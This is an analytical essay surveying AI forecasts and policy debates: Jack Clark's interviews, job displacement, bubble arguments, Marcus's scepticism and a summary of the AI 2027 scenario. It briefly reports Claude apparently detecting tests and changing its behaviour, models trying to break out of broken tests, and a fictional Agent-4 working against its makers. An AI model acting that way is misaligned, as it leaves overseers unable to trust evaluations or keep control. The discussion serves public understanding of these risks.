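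METR (2026) estimated from code output that AI had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as fast. It cautioned that this could be too high, since AI may write wordier code than people do, or researchers may produce code that adds nothing because "vibe coding is fun". METR also noted that Anthropic put the overall gain to its research and development at "well short of" double. Both estimates can be right, since researchers who work faster still have to wait for experiments to run.

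Clark conceded that Anthropic employed more people with software engineering skills than it had two years before. Many of them now build tools to monitor the agents. He explained this with the theory of O-ring automation, in which the slowest step limits the whole process and people move to whichever step that is. One slow step at Anthropic was merging code, because people and other systems have to check it first. Once Claude was writing far more code, the company had to improve its checking. Klein suggested that the engineers must now understand their software less well than when they wrote it by hand. Clark agreed and started to describe how all of society would face this, but Klein told him not to "pass the buck".

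### AI that improves AI

Klein pointed out that in almost every frightening story about superintelligence, the key step is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same thing faster. Clark said this was happening at Anthropic only "in a very peripheral way", with AI speeding up researchers and running some experiments. He didn't claim to know how close the company was to handing over the whole process. Finding out was one of his two big projects for the year, and it would require new ways of measuring work inside the company. He called self-improvement an area for "extraordinary caution", because a system's errors compound quickly once people delegate enough to it.

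Klein accepted that everyone at the AI companies says they want to be cautious, but said that speed is almost the only advantage they have over one another, and that Anthropic had just stopped OpenAI from using Claude Code, apparently because it didn't want a rival to speed up too. Clark replied that most people would want some form of regulation if someone explained self-improvement to them. Klein said it frustrated him when AI company leaders treated regulation as a "deus ex machina", since they knew Congress had passed nothing major on AI and the main debate was over whether to stop the states from regulating it.

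Clark cited a paper he had co-written five years earlier as evidence that government can act. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed that governments build the capacity to measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society, doing some of the work themselves and paying outside groups for the rest. They warned that without this capacity, companies would release harmful technology and governments would lack the tools to respond. The United States and Britain later set up AI safety institutes to do some of this work. Clark didn't claim credit, but he said the world had gone from nothing to a generally effective testing regime for biological weapons in about two and a half years.

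That precedent is encouraging about institutions, but Klein had two good objections to relying on it. Far more money goes into making the systems faster than into testing them, and Anthropic had reported that Claude sometimes seems to detect when it is being tested and changes its behaviour. Clark had described something similar earlier in the interview, saying that when a bug makes a test impossible, a model may try every approach it can find and then try to break out of the test.

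Clark asked for an external, non-regulatory check on whether companies are really testing for self-improvement. He didn't say who would run the check, what result should cause alarm or what would happen then. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, makes a more specific proposal. Companies would have to report their systems' capabilities, any incidents and their stocks of hardware, with particular attention to progress in automating AI research. Employees who report wrongdoing would be protected. Governments would use the companies' reports to decide when to restrain development. The paper concedes that existing benchmarks often miss important capabilities, so mandatory reports could still mislead officials.

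### Entry-level jobs and buying time

Amodei has said that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within a few years. Clark was more cautious when Klein asked him about this. He expected AI to affect most such jobs but said the data showed only hints of a slowdown in graduate hiring. Asked to bet on the unemployment rate for college graduates in three years, he said it would be higher, "but not by much". A month later, in *What Is Anthropic Thinking?* (Thompson, 2026), Thompson asked him about Amodei's related forecast that unemployment could reach 20 per cent. "I don't agree with this," Clark said. He thought society could choose a different outcome, and that big changes in employment take a long time to work through the economy.

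He was less reassuring about Anthropic's own hiring. He told Klein that experienced people with good judgement were becoming more valuable to the company, while the value of junior people was "a bit more dubious", though it still hired young people who had grown up using AI. Klein objected that hiring a young journalist is partly an investment in the journalist that person will become. If firms stop hiring beginners because Claude does average work, it isn't clear where they will find experienced people later.

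Klein's main worry was that the damage would be too gradual to make anyone act. He thought government would respond, as it had during COVID, if AI threw people out of work all at once. If unemployment instead rose by 175 or 300 per cent among marketing graduates, the group he had asked Buchanan about, people could tell the unlucky ones that they should have worked harder or gone to a better school. Clark thought something like this was the default outcome. He hoped better data would change the politics, and said elected officials became more engaged once Anthropic could show them how people in their own state used Claude.

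He suggested familiar policies, such as extending unemployment support, especially for the occupations AI hits hardest, and setting up apprenticeships. If things got worse, he said, government could pay for larger social programmes or subsidise jobs in parts of the economy that need people. He told Thompson that government could subsidise wages in teaching and nursing, for example. Klein found the list depressing. He said retraining programmes have a poor record and nobody wants to stay on unemployment benefits.

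Clark argued for the extra support by saying that time is the most useful thing to give people in a changing economy, because those who have to take the first job available often end up in a worse one. He said economic research supports this. Klein agreed but doubted the argument would apply to AI. Extra time normally helps people wait out a disruption that will end, he said, but AI keeps improving while they search, so the job they retrain for may be disappearing by the time they are ready.

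Clark had no real answer to that objection. He also didn't say how many extra weeks of support people should get, how officials would decide that someone had lost a job to AI, or who would pay. His proposal was still more than Buchanan had offered a year earlier, and a legislator could turn it into a bill fairly easily by adding the missing numbers.

### The growth that would pay for it

When Klein pressed him on whether time would be enough, Clark argued that if AI displaces many workers, it must also be producing a great deal, so government could afford huge projects that create new kinds of jobs. He said this would take "profoundly large" growth and the will to build that the abundance movement wants.

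Clark had expected much less in Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* (2025), which Cowen recorded on 28 March. Asked how fast the American economy would be growing in ten years, Clark said 3 per cent in his pessimistic case and 5 per cent in his optimistic one. Other people in the field had been telling Cowen 20 or 30 per cent, which he thought absurd. Cowen estimated that AI would add half a percentage point to annual growth.

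Clark expected AI to create a small, very fast-growing part of the economy, while large parts such as healthcare would be slow to adopt it. He was also sceptical about machines in the physical world. He said AI researchers who move from software to robots meet 10,000 problems that each look minor but are crippling together. He had just read about robot hands that succeeded at a task 60 per cent of the time, which he considered too unreliable for a robot butler that would hold his baby.

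The two interviews are hard to reconcile. Cowen put normal growth at 2.2 per cent. Compared with a decade at that rate, a decade of 3 per cent growth would leave the economy about 8 per cent larger, and a decade of 5 per cent growth would leave it about 31 per cent larger. Either gain would cover longer unemployment support, but the smaller one would leave much less for huge projects, and in both cases Congress would have to move the money to the people who lost out. Clark may simply have become more optimistic. He told Cowen that he had consistently underestimated AI and might be doing so again, though he gave Klein no new number.

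### Getting AI into government offices

Cowen expected the federal government to be among the last to adopt strong AI, since parts of it still run software from the 1960s. Clark disagreed because governments say they want growth and efficiency and voters want more change than they get. But he also called the political system a "big, slow-moving cog" next to a fast one, with no gears between them. When Cowen asked how an agency such as the housing department could replace half its staff with AI, Clark said it would work only once AI was good enough to help plan the change, and that political will might fail even then.

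Clark advised agencies to deploy AI now and find out what makes it difficult. He said they should aim to put it on every employee's computer and work backwards from that goal. If someone worries about where the data goes, the agency should decide whether it cares, then either consciously ignore the problem or turn it into a short list of requirements that companies must meet to win the contract. This was his most practical suggestion in the three interviews. Clark's company sells what he was advising agencies to buy, although he said they could start with open-weight models, which they can run themselves.

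Klein said he had found almost no agenda for what the public wants AI to do, and asked whether $10 billion or $15 billion in government prizes for solving problems in health would change Anthropic's research priorities. Clark said he didn't think so, because AI companies are short of staff time and spend it where they can see a path from a working system to people who benefit from it. He said the public sector rarely offers such a path. He praised the Department of Energy's Genesis project, in which government scientists work with the AI companies to speed up research, but said the scientists needed several hack days and meetings to get a sense of what the technology could do.

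Ezra Klein's exchange with Jack Clark of Anthropic supports the abundance writers' view of government better than Anthropic's optimism. Klein told Clark that the country already has plenty of good policies it can't get through its political system, so many new ideas from AI might only add to the backlog. Clark said AI could be a "bureaucracy eating machine" if people used it well, but could create more bureaucracy if they didn't.

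### The factory and the nuclear weapon

In January 2026 Amodei compared letting Nvidia sell advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson noted that American law does not let private companies build nuclear weapons, and asked Clark why it should let them build AI for profit. According to an excerpt in The Ringer's *Anthropic Thinks AI Might Destroy the Economy. It’s Building It Anyway* (2026), Clark answered that AI is like a single factory that makes cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons. He said society has to decide how to govern the factory and which of its products people may use.

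Thompson asked again, because he wanted a "robust defense" of leaving this job to the private sector. He said people use the nuclear comparison to justify export controls and international cooperation, but drop it when it implies that private firms shouldn't control the technology. Clark said Anthropic had worked for years with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the federal agency responsible for nuclear weapons, to test its AI models' knowledge of those weapons. The company identifies which abilities are too dangerous to release, then works with government to remove them. He said much of the industry was doing the same for biological weapons.

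The factory comparison explains why a ban modelled on nuclear law would fit badly. Most uses of Claude are closer to a spreadsheet than to a bomb, and the ban would stop those uses too. But Thompson had asked who should own the factory, and Clark talked about inspecting its output. If a real factory made scooters and warheads on the same line, few people would accept the owner's promise to keep the warheads inside. The work with the nuclear agency is reassuring because the government took part, but by Clark's account the company could choose whether to seek that help.

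At the time, Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon over the use of Claude. Clark declined to discuss it when Klein asked. By the time Clark spoke to Thompson, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and the company was suing, so he could again say very little about what was the best available test of how a private developer and the state divide control over a powerful system.

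### How far to trust people who build AI

In March 2026 Clark became head of the new Anthropic Institute, which studies the effects of powerful AI and publishes what it learns. Anthropic said in its announcement that the institute has information "that only the builders of frontier AI systems possess". That is a good reason to listen to Clark, but it also means that outsiders often can't tell whether he is right. Anthropic also predicted far more dramatic progress over the next two years. Its annualised revenue had just risen from $9 billion to about $20 billion in roughly three months. Thompson thought this growth was the best single argument against an investor he had interviewed two weeks earlier, who called AI a bubble. The growth shows that customers are paying for the product, though perhaps partly because they believe forecasts like Anthropic's.

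People usually trust testimony more when it goes against the witness's own interests. Clark's growth forecast, which was much lower than his colleagues would have given, meets that standard, and so does his disagreement with Amodei about unemployment. Warnings of danger are harder to judge. Warning that a product could put half of all junior office workers out of a job also implies that the product is very capable, so Anthropic may well be sincere and still benefit. Thompson asked why the industry insists on such a strange sales pitch, and said that Henry Ford never advertised the Model T by predicting road deaths. Clark replied that technology companies had lost the public's trust by promising that social media would do only good.

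Outsiders can check some of what Clark said. Anyone can give a coding agent a task and see whether the result works, and official statistics will show whether graduate unemployment has risen by February 2029, though Clark never defined "much". Anthropic's figures for its own code are harder to check, because METR found that settling some of the doubts about them requires internal data. It is hardest for outsiders to check whether AI is starting to improve itself, and in February 2026 Anthropic also lacked the instruments to measure that properly yet.

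Clark told Cowen that Anthropic staff write down predictions about AI and then watch events overtake them, and that documents from 2024 had correctly forecast when Claude would be doing much of the company's coding. If Anthropic published such documents when staff wrote them, including the ones that turn out to be wrong, outsiders could judge its record without relying on Clark's word.

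## Derek Thompson and Matthew Yglesias on not knowing the date

Derek Thompson has discussed the future of AI with lab executives and engineers, investors, and economists, sometimes at off-the-record dinners. He summarized what they know in the title of his 25 February 2026 column, *Nobody Knows Anything*, which is screenwriter William Goldman's line about how badly Hollywood predicts its hits. Thompson wrote that the labs don't know exactly what they are building and that economists don't know how to model it.

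A stock market scare prompted the column. Citrini Research had published a story set in 2028, in which powerful AI leads to spending cuts across the economy and a massive recession. The next day, shares in many of the companies it named plunged. IBM fell 13 per cent, its worst day since 2000. A piece of fiction had moved a trillion dollars, which Thompson took as a sign of how little anyone knew.

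Even the evidence on AI's effect on jobs was thin. Thompson wrote that in August 2025 Stanford researchers reported a 13 per cent fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, but that other economists mostly wanted to "punch holes" in their methods. The Economic Innovation Group found little evidence that AI had affected unemployment.

The record of AGI forecasts also supports caution about dates. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, describes how short timelines spread through the AI world in early 2025, before forecasts became longer than they had been at the start. Many experts had switched back to short timelines by early 2026, according to an update in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*. A columnist who adopted the popular date in early 2025 would have had to change it twice within about a year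 to keep up.

That is a good reason not to commit to a date, but it doesn't show that little will happen. Thompson wrote in the same column that he wished more people took the possibility of "violent and calamitous change" seriously.

### Following one view with its opposite

Thompson wants listeners who hear an intelligent argument for one side of the AI debate to hear an opposing one in the next episode, he said when introducing his March 2026 interview with Jack Clark, according to The Ringer. The guest before Clark was Paul Kedrosky, an investor who believes AI is a bubble.

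Kedrosky had first convinced Thompson of this in September 2025. In *Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question* (Thompson, 2026), he repeated his argument that countries building canals, railways or fibre-optic networks nearly always build too much, and that the assets can't pay off the debt that financed them. Railways were a very good idea, but companies eventually abandoned roughly half of the track they laid in the peak years of the mid-19th century. Kedrosky thinks AI is especially fragile because it combines loose credit, property, new technology and government policy, the four ingredients of the worst earlier infrastructure bubbles.

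Thompson's *Why AI Is Not a Bubble* (2025) restated the case for a bubble with numbers. Companies would spend about $400 billion on AI data centres that year and earn about $60 billion from AI, a ratio of more than six to one. The ratio was about four to one in the fibre-optic boom and two to one for the American railways of the 1870s. But by then almost everyone seemed to agree with Kedrosky, and Thompson disliked sharing a consensus view, so he invited another investor, Azeem Azhar. In *Everybody Thinks AI Is a Bubble. What If They’re Wrong?* (Thompson, 2025), Azhar argued that dot-com companies had built websites nobody visited, whereas customers were paying billions of dollars for AI.

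Thompson later changed his mind because Anthropic and OpenAI had released agents that sold so well that revenue was beginning to catch up with spending. He called Kedrosky in March 2026 and asked him to "try to convince me again". Kedrosky suggested that the boom might be a sugar high that would fade once most software engineers had adopted the tools. By 16 April, in *The AI Vibe Shift Has Officially Arrived* (2026), Thompson thought the industry's main problem was a shortage of computing power, not of customers. He now preferred to compare AI with the early electricity industry, which struggled to keep up with demand.

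In his own version of the March interview, also titled *Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question* (2026), Thompson defended these reversals. He wrote that saying "I'm uncertain about the future" is honest but extremely boring, so he tries to make falsifiable predictions and accepts that he will often change his mind. But the prediction he was revising was about revenue, and an investment bubble is compatible with almost any AGI timeline, since a company could go bankrupt in 2027 and its competitors could still build AGI in 2030. Kedrosky himself says that AI is incredibly important.

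Thompson is aware of this problem. In *The Doomsday Scenario for AI and Jobs* (2026), he complained that people mix up whether AI is useful, whether it can think, whether it is a bubble, and whether it is good or bad. None of these questions is about when AGI will arrive. Alternating between guests lets listeners hear both sides, but it doesn't tell them how likely each side is to be right, and they may wrongly conclude from the equal time that the odds are even.

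### Anton Korinek on what happens if AI succeeds

On 18 November 2025, after several shows about a possible AI bubble, Thompson took what he called the opposite premise and asked what would happen to the economy if the AI labs were right. His guest on *How Superintelligent AI Could Upend Work and Politics* was Anton Korinek, a University of Virginia economist who used to study financial crises. Korinek saw plenty of speculative frenzy in AI, but he expected the technology to matter more in the medium term than any previous invention.

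Thompson asked why anyone should believe company founders who need investors to think their product is enormous. Korinek replied that AGI by the end of the decade was "still a bet", and gave three reasons for taking it seriously. First, AI systems improve predictably as companies give them more computing power, although such trends sometimes stop. Second, he tests the systems for his guides to using AI in research, and their progress had astonished him each time. Third, the human brain is a neural network that is generally intelligent, so an artificial one might be too. Only the first reason helps much in estimating when AGI will arrive, because the brain is evidence that general intelligence is possible but not of how long it takes to build.

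Yglesias answers the question about motives differently. In Slow Boring's *It’s not “bad marketing” from A.I. companies*, he argued that telling the public your product may cause extinction and permanent unemployment is such bad messaging that people should consider whether it is messaging at all. OpenAI's founders held these beliefs long before they had much to sell, which is a reason to think they are sincere, though they could still be wrong about dates.

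Korinek and Thompson also discussed "quiet AGI versus loud AGI". Quiet AGI seems to mean AGI that spreads through workplaces without much notice, and loud AGI seems to mean AGI whose arrival everyone would notice. If AGI came quietly, officials waiting for an obvious starting date might never see one.

They also discussed Baumol's cost disease, named after the economist William Baumol, which explains why services that depend on people's time become more expensive as other work becomes more productive. Suppose an office worker and a carer each earn $20 an hour, and a report or a patient visit takes an hour. Counting only wages, each costs $20. AI then lets the office worker write four reports an hour, and competition for staff raises her wage to $40, so a report costs $10. The carer still makes one visit an hour, but her employer has to pay her about $40 too, or she will leave for an office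 job. A visit now costs $40. A family that buys ten reports and ten visits used to spend $400, half of it on care. It now spends $500, 80 per cent of it on care.

This is mildly reassuring about jobs, because spending moves towards work that machines can't do, but less reassuring for governments, which pay for a lot of teaching and care. The example also depends on offices still needing people, since competition for office staff is what raises the carer's pay. If AI wrote the reports alone, former office workers would look for care jobs and push wages down. If robots could do the caring as well, people would have no obvious sector to move to, and mass unemployment would be much more plausible.

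Thompson returned to this problem in May 2026 with Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago. In *The Case Against the AI Job Apocalypse* (Thompson, 2026), Imas described an argument by Philip Trammell that reverses Baumol's prediction about spending. AI might create so many attractive new goods, such as immersive concerts without human performers, that people spend nearly all their money on them and the share going to human labour falls towards zero. As a counterexample, Imas cited Starbucks, which automated its shops in the early 2020s and then brought back baristas because it had automated too much. One coffee chain can't settle the question, but it shows that customers may value a person's involvement even when a machine can make the drink. Thompson called an AI jobs apocalypse implausible in this episode, though he first asked Imas for the strongest case that it could happen.

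### The policies Korinek proposed

The Korinek episode promised policies to prevent an "AGI Great Depression". Korinek had explained his approach to the Richmond Federal Reserve's magazine two months earlier, in Sablik's *Anton Korinek* (2025). He thought governments should take seriously a lab chief executive's warning of 20 per cent unemployment within one to five years, while accepting that it might not happen. He wanted them to write plans now for several scenarios, including the radical ones, and activate the right plan once they could see how AI had developed.

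Korinek's most specific proposal concerned tax. He said labour provides about two-thirds of income and probably more than two-thirds of tax revenue. If its share of revenue were two-thirds, a 30 per cent fall in labour income would cut revenue by about 20 per cent at unchanged tax rates, just as more people needed help. He would first shift taxes towards consumption. If human consumption also became a smaller part of the economy, he would tax the capital behind the AI systems.

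Korinek told Sablik his best guess was that the labs' public timelines were "not too wrong". He sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, which is relevant to weighing that guess. But scenario planning doesn't depend on his guess, since someone who expects AGI in 2045 can still want the Treasury to know what it would tax if wages collapsed. Deciding what would activate each plan is difficult, because unemployment can rise for many reasons and officials will argue about which one they are seeing.

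### Josh Tyrangiel on jobs and inattentive politicians

On 13 February 2026, Thompson published *The Doomsday Scenario for AI and Jobs*, a conversation with Josh Tyrangiel, who had written the Atlantic cover story "America Isn't Ready for What AI Will Do to Jobs". They considered three possibilities: AI might displace few workers, as Excel did, change work greatly but slowly, or change it greatly and very fast.

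Thompson thought history was the best argument for the first two. The telephone dates from 1876 but did not reach half of American households until the 1940s. Tyrangiel said electricity took four or five decades to spread, partly because many factories stood on top of their own steam engines and their owners saw no reason to scrap buildings they had just paid for.

AI could spread faster than electricity did. Electricity needed people to install it, whereas Tyrangiel said AI can help install itself by connecting to a company's data and fixing problems as they arise. Pressure from Wall Street could also speed it up. Chief executives told him they liked their workforces and would prefer to take their time, but investors who had watched them spend billions on AI expected financial results now. Cutting jobs is the quickest way to show some, even if the automation doesn't work very well yet. Tyrangiel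 was more worried about this pressure than about the technology's speed. The pressure also weakens the link between AGI timelines and job losses, since a company can dismiss people because it expects, perhaps wrongly, that AI will do their work.

The podcast's notes for *America Isn't Ready for What AI Will Do to Jobs* included the question of why nobody in politics seemed to be paying close enough attention. Tyrangiel gave PBS part of an answer in April, in Bennett and Jacobson's *How worried should Americans be as AI threatens jobs*. Older economists told him that the labour market would adjust if the change took a decade or more. Younger economists accepted the older ones' data but thought their elders misunderstood the technology. They warned that it would be too late to act by the time job losses appeared in the statistics, and wanted plans now for unemployment of 10 or 15 per cent.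 Chief executives also privately wanted the federal government to lead contingency planning, but reserved the right to oppose regulation in public. In Washington, Tyrangiel found that most mainstream lawmakers weren't thinking about it.

So a legislator could see unalarming statistics, hear economists disagree and hear no public requests from executives. Ideology may have added to this. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that many on the left treat language models as word-guessing programs and so consider questions about their future settled. Some politicians have since become much more vocal. In Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Representative Yassamin Ansari says Congress can't wait until 2027 and calls for a pause in advanced AI development.

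### Yglesias's writer's block

In *A.I. progress is giving me writer’s block* (Slow Boring, 18 February 2026), Matthew Yglesias described how uncertainty about AI affects a policy columnist. He had wanted to write about schools. Until around 1970, many of the most talented women in America taught in public schools for low pay because few other professional careers were open to them. As those careers opened up, schools lost some of that talent. Yglesias thought that if AI sharply reduced demand for lawyers and accountants but could not replace teachers, more of the people who would have gone into law or accounting might teach instead, and children would benefit.

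He pitched the article to Kate, who asked whether the same process might greatly reduce the value of a traditional education. Claude objected that lower white-collar pay would improve teacher recruitment only over the long term, and AI would keep advancing in the meantime. A student who starts a four-year teaching degree in 2026 won't have her own class until 2030, and a school replaces most of its staff only as older teachers leave. By then AI may have changed what pupils need to learn, or what their teachers could earn in other jobs.

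Good teachers would still matter if academic skills lost some of their market value, because schools also look after children and teach them to get along with one another. So neither objection shows that the idea is wrong, but both change how much a government should pay to attract good teachers. Yglesias concluded that the problem affects "basically every medium-run policy debate", because each one turns into an argument about the future of AI. He added that most people arguing about AI are actually arguing about how impressive the present models are, which doesn't help settle those debates.

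Thompson came close to the same view in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), where he wrote that the most urgent disputes over AI policy are really about whether AI is "normal". He was referring to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. Thompson thought most of the evidence fitted their view, then asked what would follow if AI began to improve itself. Narayanan has since made a similar reservation in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), where he defends the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, though he denies that any lab milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

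### DeLong's reply

In *Reacting to Matt Yglesias's Confession*, the economist Brad DeLong was impatient with Yglesias's writer's block. By DeLong's account, Yglesias finds it plausible both that AI will level off as one more major invention and that it will become a superintelligence that dominates the future. Yglesias admitted that it would be "not a very good article" if he proposed a "Police for America" programme to recruit new kinds of people into policing while warning that humans might lose control of the planet.

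DeLong thinks Yglesias has absorbed too much of the mood around the AI labs, which reminds DeLong of the enthusiasm for cryptocurrency that Klein once encountered in San Francisco. DeLong expects AI to matter more than Bitcoin and thinks more genuine technologists are behind it, but he sees no evidence of "the rapid total overturning of human society".

DeLong based this on the history of technology. He estimates that since about 1875, technology has improved by about 2 per cent a year, which doubles it every 35 years. In each generation, about 80 per cent of the economy becomes 25 per cent more efficient, while the other 20 per cent becomes at least five times as efficient. (These figures are consistent, since 0.8 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.) DeLong thinks the learned professions are now in that 20 per cent. This is uncomfortable for people like him and Yglesias, but mechanical drills and catapults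 disrupted other people's skills in the past.

This usefully corrects the idea that a revolution in office work must be a revolution in everything. But DeLong's figures also show that the pace of progress can change abruptly. He puts growth during the Industrial Revolution at 100 per cent a century. Someone in 1875 who expected that rate to continue would have predicted that technology would double over the next hundred years. Instead, it grew about sevenfold, at 2 per cent a year. The absence of upheaval so far is good evidence against claims that it has already happened, but weaker evidence about self-improving AI, which would be a new cause of growth.

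DeLong's practical objection is harder to answer. He wrote that people will have problems over the next decade whatever AI does, and that dealing with those problems includes investing in the people who will face later ones. He called giving up because everything might change "certainly not helpful".

### What a government can decide without a date

Thompson could call AI a bubble in October and drop the idea by April with little consequence for anyone. A legislature has less freedom to change its mind, because it passes budgets before it knows what will happen that year and makes pension promises that last for decades. Postponing a decision about AI is also a policy choice, since it keeps the existing taxes and benefits in force.

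A writer at The Argument described a forecast that ranged from human extinction to ordinary growth as "almost comically unhelpful", but more honest than many other analyses of AI. In *Minimum Standards for Taking AI Seriously*, Hamilton Nolan suggests that officials treat this uncertainty as they would in disaster planning, since a city prepares for hurricanes even when it doesn't know whether one will hit.

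Suppose a state could spend $100 million on a system for paying emergency wage support that would prevent $2 billion of harm if mass layoffs came within ten years. By a rough calculation, the spending makes sense if the chance of those layoffs is above 5 per cent. An official who puts it at 10 per cent and one who puts it at 60 per cent should both vote for the system, and neither needs to predict the year. If the system cost $1 billion, the threshold would be 50 per cent and they would disagree.

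Yglesias's claim is therefore too broad. Debates about cheap measures that also work in a slow transition don't turn into arguments about AI's future. For example, a state could make it easier for lawyers to qualify as teachers and would lose little if few applied. His claim is much stronger for expensive, long-lasting commitments, such as a large permanent rise in teachers' pay to attract people who would otherwise become lawyers. A government needs at least a rough probability to decide on those, and it can't get one from the view that "nobody knows anything".

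In *Nobody Knows Anything*, Thompson quoted Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, imagining that someone could press a button and replace two million truck drivers, whose next jobs might pay $25,000 a year instead of $120,000. Thompson took Dimon's opening words, "What if", as a sign that serious people had been reduced to telling stories. But contingency planning has to begin with that question, and Dimon went on to say that business and government should start thinking today about how to respond, before it happens.

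Yglesias had also moved on to proposals by 14 September 2026, when he published *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I.* He admitted he had seen little significance in the news that Jacob Coxon, a senior Anthropic employee, had resigned over the risk of human extinction, but the resignation became a national story after the attack on Hugging Face. Yglesias had been following AI safety since 2021 and blamed his misjudgement on being too familiar with the subject.

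## How well the short timelines have held up

In March 2025, Klein agreed with his callers, who expected AGI in two or three years, or between March 2027 and March 2028. He also said it would come during Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. Neither deadline had arrived by early December 2026, so it was too early to call the forecast wrong, but there was already a lot of evidence on whether it would prove right.

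### Gary Marcus's "almost zero chance"

Marcus replied to Klein the same week. He accepted Buchanan's definition of AGI as reasonable but saw "almost zero chance" of it arriving within two to three years. He and Klein were therefore arguing about the same event and dates, which is rare in this debate.

Marcus listed four abilities that he thinks AGI needs and language models lack: reliably applying an abstraction to cases unlike those in the training data, reasoning over abstractions, keeping track of individuals and their properties without making things up, and understanding complex sentence structure. He had published the same list in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*. Because no one had found a principled solution to any of the four after a quarter of a century and about half a trillion dollars, he thought it very unlikely that all of them would be solved within three years. One of his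 examples was that OpenAI's o1-mini failed at multiplying 20-digit numbers, which a good calculator gets right every time.

He also thought the companies' usual method of building bigger models was reaching its limits. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had reportedly meant to be GPT-5, had arrived late and to mixed reviews. xAI's Grok 3, 15 times the size of its predecessor, had also disappointed people. Klein had not discussed either model's reception or the possible limits of scaling.

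The list of missing abilities has held up better than the evidence about bigger models. Systems still make odd errors, but the companies found other ways to improve them, and OpenAI released o3 only six weeks later. Marcus had also written that AI replacing the best human scientists within a few years was "not going to happen", because even friendly reviewers saw no originality in its research reports. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that in November 2026 Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, in a form that a computer can check line by line. If the proof stands, it is hard to keep saying that these systems contribute nothing original, though one proof produced with a human partner doesn't mean they can replace mathematicians.

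Marcus has shortened his timeline too. 80,000 Hours, drawing on an article by Helen Toner, listed him and the AI researcher Yann LeCun in early 2026 among sceptics who used to think human-level AI was decades away and now think it is about ten years away. In September 2026 Marcus still denied that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. So he may well be right about Klein's dates, but "almost zero" was too confident.

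Marcus also argued that export controls on chips and huge investments in data centres rest on the assumption that AGI is near and that language models will lead to it, so the government should hedge by funding research into other approaches. He thought Buchanan's call for intellectual humility supported his doubts about the timeline. Klein emailed him to say that Buchanan had probably meant uncertainty about what to do, not about when AGI would arrive, and Marcus conceded that Klein might be right.

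### AI 2027, step by step

A month after Klein's interview, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, the most detailed account of how AGI might arrive that fast. It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain almost month by month, and draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland has an excellent record in forecasting competitions.

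In the scenario, OpenBrain's strategy is to build AI that speeds up AI research. The agents of mid-2025 can order a burrito but fail at many other tasks. By early 2026, coding agents let the company improve its algorithms 50 per cent faster than it could without them. Better algorithms account for only about half of AI progress. The rest comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at its normal pace, so overall progress speeds up by about 25 per cent.

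In March 2027 a model called Agent-3 becomes a superhuman coder, meaning it can do any coding task that OpenBrain's best engineer can, faster and more cheaply. The company runs 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times normal speed. Even so, OpenBrain's algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would with people alone, because experiments still need chips and Agent-3 is not yet good at deciding which experiments to run, a skill the field calls research taste. By September its successor, Agent-4, has research taste too, and its copies make a year of algorithmic progress every week.

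In AI 2027, officials learn about AI progress late and understand only part of it. OpenBrain briefs the White House and the Pentagon on Agent-2 in February 2027, mostly because only the executive branch could stop the company. A staffer writes a memo of options, including nationalisation. Advisers from the tech industry persuade the President not to take major action, so he only adds security requirements to a contract. Chinese spies then steal the model. By May, the President's circle agrees that AGI is probably imminent but disagrees about what that implies, and most of the government still underestimates the pace of progress.

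In August the White House takes the matter seriously, mainly as an arms race with China. It draws up plans to give rival companies' data centres to OpenBrain and to attack Chinese ones, and it asks a much smaller group what to do if an AI goes rogue. OpenBrain had promised to show its models to Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it tells the institute nothing because it decides that only public release counts as deployment. Buchanan had complained in March that officials depend on what companies choose to tell them, and much of the plot results from that dependence.

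In October 2027 a whistleblower gives the New York Times a memo suggesting that Agent-4 is working against its makers. A committee of OpenBrain managers and government officials must then decide whether to stop using it, knowing that a Chinese rival is two months behind. The story has two endings. In the "race" ending OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, and by December an AI is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote the "slowdown" ending as the most likely way for humans to stay in control from such a bad position, but they don't recommend it as a plan.

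A note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025 explains that 2027 was the team's modal year for AGI, the single most likely one, and that their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI was more likely than not, were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10 per cent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 per cent in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028 and 10 per cent in 2029, and spreads the rest over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total passes 50 per cent. When the team published the scenario, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. Kokotajlo's had been close to the scenario's dates when they started writing, as Lifland explained in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026).

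Many people saw the title, which made this distinction easy to miss. 80,000 Hours, which contributed a video, describes huge levels of popular coverage. Kevin Frazier interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland for the Lawfare podcast on 15 April 2025, six days after he applied the abundance argument to AI policy (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report*, 2025).

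### Why opinion swung back and forth

Short timelines were fashionable in early 2025 largely because of reasoning models such as o1 and o3. Companies train these by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and learns from the attempts that reach the right answer. This works well in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer. Many people in the industry hoped the skill would carry over to messier tasks, such as booking a flight or organising an event, but 80,000 Hours explains that by late 2025 it mostly hadn't.

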